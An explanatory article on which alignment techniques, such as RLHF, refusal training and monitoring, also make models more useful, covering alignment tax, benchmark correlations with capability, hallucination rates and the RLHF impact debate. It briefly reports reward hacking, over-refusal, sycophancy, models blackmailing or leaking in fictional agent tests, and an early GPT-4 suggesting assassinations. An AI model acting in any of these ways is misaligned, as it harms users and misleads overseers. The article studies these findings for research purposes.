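# Which AI alignment techniques also make AI more useful, and which do not

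## What it means for a safety method to be separable from usefulness

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. AI safety is the wider field of work that lowers the chance of serious harm from these systems. Much of this work also improves the product. A chatbot that follows instructions more closely is less likely to do something nobody asked for, and customers will pay more for it. Other safety work leaves the product unchanged, and some makes it slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests. This difference affects which methods AI companies adopt on their own and which need outside funding.

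Alignment and usefulness overlap partly by definition. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Developers intend their products to be useful, so a more aligned model in this sense is nearly always a more useful one. It is more informative to ask whether a method that reduces a particular harm also makes the model more useful. The paper names two such harms: accidents, in which a system acts in a way that no one intended, and misuse, in which a user gets help that the developer did not want to give. Reducing the risk of either is a safety benefit, with or without a gain in usefulness.

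### From base model to product

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers collect and clean a very large body of writing, then train the model on it in a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text even when the user wants an answer.

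Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers to imitate, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people who rate the answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

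Developers turn a trained model into a product by building it into a system with an interface, web access, content filters and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with such components. An agent is a model inside software that lets it plan, use tools such as a browser, and pursue a goal with little supervision. After release, the company watches how people use the system and updates it.

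Safety methods enter this sequence at different points:

- Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before pretraining, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
- Preference training, of which RLHF is the best-known form, is post-training that rewards the answers people or AI graders prefer.
- Better grading, also in post-training, helps the people or AI systems that score answers to catch errors, which leaves less room for reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended).
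- Refusal training and adversarial training teach the model, again in post-training, to decline harmful requests, including ones that an attacker has disguised.
- Safeguard classifiers, separate models that developers add when they build the product, check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones.
- Interpretability research looks inside a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs.
- Monitoring follows an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, while it works, so that someone or something can step in.
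- Tests for failures that customers do not see, such as deception, mostly take place before release, and developers may then train against what they find.

Companies use several of these methods together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this practice defence-in-depth. Each layer has holes, and a second layer may catch what the first lets through. As a result, nobody can tell what effect a single method had by looking at the finished model, whose popularity may depend heavily on one method and not at all on another.

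### Separable and coupled methods

Usefulness is a model's value to its developer and customers. It covers how well the model performs tasks, how easy it is to use, its speed and price, and the range of jobs people can trust it with. A safety method is *separable* if a developer can get its safety benefit without also making the model more useful. It is *coupled* if the same step produces both the safety benefit and the gain in usefulness, so the developer cannot get one without the other.

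These labels fit particular uses of a technique better than the technique as a whole. Guest and colleagues point out, for example, that researchers have used RLHF both to make models write better summaries and to make them more likely to decline harmful requests. OpenAI used two rounds of RLHF on GPT-4, the first to make it as helpful as possible and the second to make it more harmless. A tester who worked with the version between the two rounds found that it would try to satisfy any request. When he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, it proposed assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. This is decent evidence that most of GPT-4's helpfulness and much of its protection against misuse came from different steps, though both used the same algorithm. It is weaker evidence that protection against accidents came from a separate step, since a model that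 follows instructions well is already less likely to do things its user did not intend.

A separable method may leave usefulness unchanged or reduce it, and companies treat these cases differently. Some researchers build "model organisms of misalignment", which are models with deliberately induced faults, to study under controlled conditions. The company pays for salaries and computing, but its product does not change because customers never use these models. Refusal training that goes too far, however, produces over-refusal, where the assistant declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Customers notice this and may switch to a competitor.

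Whether data filtering is separable from usefulness depends on what the developer removes. Removing detailed instructions for making a biological weapon would make a model less useful to few customers. Bengio and colleagues use coding ability to illustrate what they describe as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because it is highly valuable to legitimate users but also helps people who want to attack computer systems. A developer that kept its model from learning to code well would make it less useful to both groups.

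Such losses are usually called the *alignment tax*, meaning the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, and the developer has to choose between an unaligned system and no system at all.

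The scale in that entry stops at zero, but the tax can also be negative, when safety work improves the model. Its value depends on the baseline, so anyone measuring it has to choose one first. A preference-trained assistant is far more useful than the base model it came from, so its tax is negative by that comparison. The same assistant may well show a small positive tax when compared with an otherwise identical model trained only to be helpful, which never refuses.

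### Three routes from safety work to usefulness

The gains in usefulness discussed so far have been direct effects. A technique's *direct effect* is the change in a model's usefulness when a developer applies the technique to it. For example, when a developer uses RLHF to improve a model's summaries, the developer that did the work benefits immediately.

Safety research can also help people who never apply the safety method. A finding about how networks function may help them build a better network. This is *research spillover*, which the literature also calls a capability externality. Guest and colleagues give an example from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. In 2023, Poli and colleagues wrote that their work on increasing the amount of text a model can take in at one time "would not have been possible" without inspiration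 from that field. Examining a network does not change its answers, so the interpretability research did not directly affect the models it examined, but it helped a different team with a later design.

One acknowledgement of this kind shows that spillover happens but gives little indication of its size. Guest and colleagues themselves doubt that it is a major effect of alignment work. Many people are already trying to build more capable models, and an accidental contribution from safety research may not add much to what they would find anyway.

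The third route is the *deployment effect*, the usefulness gained when a safeguard lets a company release a model, or a customer trust it with a job, that they otherwise would not. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that all three applied stronger protections to those models, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not make a model better at writing code or summarising contracts, but it is worth a great deal to the company if the company would not sell the model without it. It is hard to say how much credit the safeguards deserve, because nobody outside the companies knows whether they would have released the models anyway.

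A method can therefore be separable from usefulness in its direct effect but still be tied to it indirectly. Monitoring is perhaps the clearest case. A monitor does not improve the work it watches, and running it adds a small computing cost, so its direct effect is separable. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring and intervention tools as nearly universal on the most advanced systems, although developers apply them with varying rigour. It also notes that people often regard these tools as an essential part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Where a release depends on that argument, the monitor's safety benefit also gives it commercial value.

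Interpretability has no direct effect on a model's usefulness as long as researchers only inspect the model. It has some spillover, and it might gain a deployment effect through the law. Guest and colleagues observed in 2023 that several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions in certain settings to be explainable. Under such rules, a company that could explain its model's decisions could sell the model in places closed to rivals who couldn't explain theirs.

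Counting the deployment effect would make almost every safeguard that works a coupled one, since lower risk is always some reason to release a model more widely. The word "separable" would then rarely apply, so it is better to state each time whether a safeguard adds usefulness directly or through wider deployment. Unlike the direct effect, the deployment effect exists only if a developer, a customer or a regulator would otherwise have held the model back.

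Wider deployment is also not always good for the public. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which safety work makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because the developer collects much of the profit and bears only part of the harm.

### Where the question came from

The worry that safety research makes AI more useful is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that the world probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect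 against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines and sensors before weapons. He counted developments that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security. Bostrom did not include AI among the technologies to delay. He thought superintelligence was worth having early, despite its own dangers, because it could help with the other risks.

Later writers applied the idea to AI itself. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* advises safety researchers to watch for their work's side effects on capabilities and to speed up safety relative to capabilities. It gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Guest and colleagues add that merely making a model more useful could speed up the next generation of models, because it brings in revenue for further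 training and because useful models help with AI research. A method that makes today's model safer could leave the world worse off if safeguards do not keep pace.

The term "alignment tax" came from a different worry, about the cost of alignment. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a careful project would finish later than a careless one because it would need extra code and testing and could not do everything in the fastest way. The earliest use of the phrase cited in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He said that either developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers do not mind accepting it.

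The two traditions lead to different reactions when a safety method also improves the product. People concerned mainly with the tax will welcome the method because companies will adopt it without persuasion, while those concerned mainly with externalities will want to know how much it speeds up other AI development.

Guest and colleagues argue that governments and foundations should favour the work that reduces large-scale risk most for each gain in usefulness, because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. Public money for coupled methods might only replace what companies would have spent. Their candidates, several of which come from a 2022 list by Hendrycks and Woodside, include training models not to seek power, making them honest, and detecting when they behave in unfamiliar ways. Even these are not clear-cut, since some work on honesty also makes everyday answers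 more accurate, which customers want. Guest and colleagues report that reviewers of their paper disagreed with some of the examples.

A company's *safety share*, the part of its research money, staff or computing that goes to safety, also depends on how methods are classified. A company that counts preference training as safety research will show a larger share than one that counts it as product development, even if both do the same work.

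## How the link between safety and usefulness is measured

Researchers measure the link between safety and usefulness in two main ways. They test a single model before and after applying a safety technique, or they collect scores for many finished models and check whether the more capable ones also score better on safety. The before-and-after test better isolates a technique's effect. Comparing many models is of little use for judging any one technique, but it helps identify which safety scores tend to rise as models become more capable.

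### One model, before and after

The before-and-after test puts a number on the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training, minus its score afterwards:

tax = score before − score after

The tax is the old version's score minus the new version's, so a positive tax is a loss and a negative tax is a gain. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests, and its score on an exam falls from 80 to 77. The tax is 80 − 77 = 3 points. The developer then shows users answers from both versions side by side, and they prefer the new version 70% of the time. On this measure the old version scores 30 and the new one 70, so the tax is 30 − 70 = −40 points. The same training made the model less useful by one measure and more useful by the other.

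Sun and colleagues found both a positive and a negative tax from a single training run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a safety dataset of about 10,000 examples. Its score on StrongReject, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.3. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 57.1, a tax of about 10 points. On HHH, the researchers' second test of helpfulness, its score rose from 86.6 to 87.9, a tax of −1.3. The model also gained 1.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that gain means little because both scores were below 25%, about what random guessing would score on a four-option test.

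Averaging over many tests does not settle whether the link is positive or negative, because the result depends on which tests researchers choose and how they weight them. For this model, Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 20.19% across ten tests of safety and general ability. That figure is the mean of ten percentage changes, and it depends heavily on WildChat, a collection of real conversations used as a safety test. The WildChat score rose from 15.8 to 50, an increase of 216%. The average change across the other nine tests was a loss of about 1.6%. The researchers advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

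The starting point matters too. The formula starts from a pretrained model, but the Llama model in this experiment had already been through post-training as an assistant. The 10-point loss on IFEval is therefore the price of extra safety training on top of whatever Meta had already done. (The main purpose of the paper is to propose a training method that makes such losses smaller.)

The strength of this measure is that the two versions differ only in the safety step, so that step must have caused any difference larger than chance variation. But outsiders can rarely use it on commercial models, because companies do not usually release the version from before the step. It also measures only the step's direct effect, not any research spillover.

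### Many models compared

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the other approach. The title word refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, made this easy because a more capable model would score higher on them anyway. They checked this in five steps:

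1. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.
3. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. They called this combination the capabilities component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models.
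4. They used those weights to give each model a single capabilities score. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.
5. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared this order with the order by capabilities score. The result is a Spearman correlation. It is 100% if the two orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

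For scale, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
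| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | GCG attack | −28.4% |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
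| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. WMDP consists of questions about dangerous subjects, and a model scores as safer when it gets them wrong. A model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology, so the test's design makes a strong negative correlation almost inevitable. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more surprising, because nothing about that test requires a more capable model to agree with its users more.

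Ren and colleagues also found that arguments about what a benchmark should measure were a poor guide to what it did measure. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to deliberately confusing text are both called "adversarial robustness", but ANLI, an older benchmark of confusing text, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations. They therefore recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. In the conference version, they argued that safety research should favour measures that do not follow scale closely.

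### Correlation and cause

These figures describe benchmarks, but separability is a property of techniques. A strong correlation between two scores across past models does not show that any particular technique raised both.

The LessWrong user shash42 raised a related objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues' (2024) LessWrong summary of the study. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety work, so safety scores could rise along with capability even if capability contributed nothing. The correlation would also change if developers changed their habits. For example, the correlation for WMDP could become positive if they began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models. Someone who wanted a low correlation could even get one by choosing which models to include.

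The co-author adamk accepted that the correlations do not show causation and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. adamk also suggested that the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques or from the same family.

The results for base models answer part of the objection better. These models have not been through preference or refusal training, so improvements in those methods cannot explain their scores. Yet the correlations were similar: 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 64.2% for MT-Bench and −65.6% for sycophancy. Much of the relationship therefore seems to exist before most safety work begins. This doesn't rule out other causes, such as better filtering of newer models' training text.

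A strong correlation between safety and capability scores can also mean that safety research has succeeded. The LessWrong summary describes an ideal training technique as one that makes many safety properties improve along with capability. If every developer adopted such a technique, scores on the relevant benchmarks would closely track capability, but only because of the technique. A high correlation therefore supports, at most, a forecast that more capable models will keep scoring better as long as developers train them in much the same way.

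Another weakness of rank correlations is that they ignore the size of the differences between scores. If every model scores nearly the same on a safety benchmark, no company can advertise a large advance on it, even if the ranking closely follows capability. The commenter nostalgebraist made this point, and adamk largely agreed.

### Newer and larger samples

The chat models in *Safetywashing* date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Studies from 2026 support its finding that some safety scores rise with capability and others do not, but they give reasons to distrust individual figures.

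The nearest thing to an update is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. It dropped eight of the benchmarks because they barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern was different for tests of refusal, where models that were better at declining harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

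Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI model, tended to rank models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. Format predicted agreement better than subject did. This is a problem for *Safetywashing*, because many of its capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, as are TruthfulQA and QuALITY, so some of the correlation between them may come from skill at that kind of test. That skill is unlikely to explain all of the paper's results, since MT-Bench uses open conversation and still correlated with capability at 78.7%.

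In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting a version of the bias benchmark BBQ that mostly measures question-answering ability. Developers have continued to do this, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

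The evidence is less settled for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge exams into a capability score and compared it with how models behaved. Across 20 models, the score correlated at 60% with success on customer-service tasks. Across 21 models, it correlated at −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, which suggests that more capable models behaved worse. When the researchers expanded the sample to 40, the second correlation weakened to −16%, and they could not tell from the data whether the change was real or due to chance.

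They also found that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −64%, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 2%. The sample of 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* is also fairly small by this standard, particularly as several come from the same developers.

Wang and colleagues also compared models within individual developers, which partly makes the comparison that adamk recommended. Among models from the same company, capability and avoidance of blackmail or leaks had an average correlation of only −14%, and the direction varied between companies. Models with similar exam scores but different developers often differed in safety. The data do not establish why, but they are consistent with developers having considerable room to make a model safer or less safe at a given level of capability,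 as one would expect if some safety techniques are separable.

Safety benchmarks also measure several different things, so a single correlation between "safety" and capability is misleading. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%. The strictness of a model's refusals was almost unrelated to its truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and concluded that researchers still understand the relationship between capability and safety poorly. They recommended reporting the two separately.

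### Accuracy and admitting ignorance

Some safety goals, such as factual honesty, need to be split into parts before anyone measures them. A model can avoid stating a falsehood by knowing the right answer or by admitting that it does not know. Accuracy rises with capability, as the 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA suggests. Admitting ignorance depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about the weather.

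Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways and got very different results. The RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy among chat models. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, had a 95.5% correlation.

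The difference arises because the Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term called refinement, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its score is all refinement, or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, but its refinement is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its total of 0.10 is much better despite its worse calibration. A company could therefore report an improved Brier score as progress on honesty when its model had only learned more facts.

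Ordinary benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, observed that this rewards models, and the labs that train them, for attempting every question instead of admitting ignorance. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

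Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Around the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, which implies that it got about 22 questions in every 100 wrong and guessed on roughly 70% of those it could not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, despite an implied accuracy of only about 59%, because it usually declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

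Even a very small model can achieve a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking in September, at 1%. But a low rate means little by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Rates can also change greatly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of such questions, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm had revised its questions in the meantime, so the higher rate may not mean the model got worse.

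A developer's own figures can look quite different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. These numbers are not comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis, which leaves out every question the model got right. That percentage will therefore be high for any model that rarely says it doesn't know, even one that makes few mistakes overall.

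Whether training a model to admit ignorance carries a tax again depends on the measure. Suppose a model guesses on 20 questions of a 100-question exam and gets five of them right. If its developer trains it to decline all 20, its accuracy falls by five points, which is a positive tax. On a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guesses earned five points and lost 15, so declining raises the score by ten and the tax is negative. A customer who uses the model for legal research would probably prefer the second test, because a confident wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer.

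## Preference training, which aligns the model and makes the product in one step

Preference training, whose standard form is RLHF, is the clearest example of an alignment technique that also makes a model more useful. Models trained this way follow instructions more closely and invent fewer facts, and customers pay for both.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 base model, into a family of assistants called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, gives RLHF a reasonable starting point.

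Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking contains many pairs (nine answers make 36), and each pair records which answer the rater preferred.

OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

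loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, A is the answer the rater preferred, B is the other answer, and r is the reward. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in reward into the probability that a rater would prefer A. If the reward model scores A two points above B, it predicts an 88% chance of that preference, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores B two points above A, the predicted chance is only 12%, and the loss is 2.13. Training averages the loss over all the pairs.

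Disagreements among raters carry over into the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose data was not used in training.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to maximise this objective:

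objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The assistant now gives the answer y with probability π(y|x), and π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.23 points of reward, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable for text like the text it learned from. Without it, the assistant might drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

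Later variants change where the preferences come from or how the model learns from them. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to choose between answers, and its choices replace many human choices. Developers can then change what they reward by editing the principles, without hiring people to rank thousands of new answers.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises the method as building the same formula for pairwise preferences into the assistant's own loss. This works because the objective above has a known best solution, in which the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can replace r with β log(π/π₀) in the pairwise loss and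 train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Another variant, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

In the best-known result of the InstructGPT work, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They still did when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. The smaller model is also much cheaper to run, which adds to its usefulness.

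Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Measured as a difference in preference rates, the alignment tax was 15 − 85 = −70 points. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

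By other measures the tax was positive. RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. In the formula, this adds a term:

\+ γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The extra term rewards the assistant for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. With this term, the model's scores fell less on every test. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, translation, and a newer version of SQuAD. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty instead worked less well: it reduced the reward considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

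Few customers would have noticed the remaining losses on public tests, which mostly cover classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Why the two gains are one change

Raters pick the better of two answers without having to say why. They usually reject answers that ignore the instruction or make something up. The reward model combines the different reasons for their choices into one score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

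Reducing invented facts, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. For a customer who wants a summary of a contract, an invented clause is a defect in the product. It is also an accident in the safety sense, since nobody intended it.

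However, preference training improves only the kinds of safety that raters reward. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. The resulting model, InstructGPT, usually did what it was asked to do. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic, but raters also liked it least in this test.

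RLHF reduced accidents and improved the product in the same step, but it did little to prevent misuse and sometimes made misuse easier. OpenAI addressed misuse of GPT-4 in a separate second round of RLHF.

### The dispute over developing it

RLHF came largely from people who worked on safety. One of them, Paul Christiano, began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. He defended the decision to work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT launched.

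Christiano argued that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can make much progress on its failures. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if someone did. He expected serious problems, because people are often bad at judging the consequences of an action, and an AI system might behave well until it could do sudden, irreversible harm. Once RLHF worked, researchers could look for such problems in real systems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human feedback. He did not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

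Christiano faced the charge that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. A commenter he calls Oliver argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Oliver thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

One of Christiano's two main replies was that RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than Oliver thought, because imitating good answers works nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its design as a conversational assistant, how easy it was to access, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

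The evidence is mixed on whether training by imitation alone works nearly as well as RLHF. In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one of the same size about 73% of the time, which suggests that it does not. But that figure does not show that customers would have rejected a chatbot trained only by imitation. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano judged the difference to be real but modest. Others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

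A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to be a test of whether a chatbot needs RLHF to succeed as a product. One commenter argued that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that its erratic behaviour made it commercially unviable. But the claim about its training was a guess by another LessWrong writer. Another commenter pointed to Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots impressed people and appeared to rely mostly on prompts and imitation.

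Christiano also replied that companies would have built RLHF anyway. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Oliver answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He added that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF by then, and he did not count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

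The figures Oliver and Christiano gave were all guesses, but the two ended up disagreeing less than their opening statements suggested. Oliver guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. He put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days. Oliver thought the extra money would speed up AI perhaps three to five times as much as other investment, because more of it would go directly towards very general systems.

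They also disagreed about how much losing a week matters. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump when they found out. He expected most of the valuable safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he thought losing a week before then mattered little. It matters more to someone who thinks society could use the early years to prepare or agree on limits.

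The critics are right only if RLHF contributed something to ChatGPT's success that imitation could not, companies would have needed considerably longer to develop it by themselves, and the harm from faster progress outweighs what safety researchers learned. Christiano's position allows RLHF to have been commercially important, but it requires RLHF's effect on the pace of AI to have been small compared with its benefits to safety.

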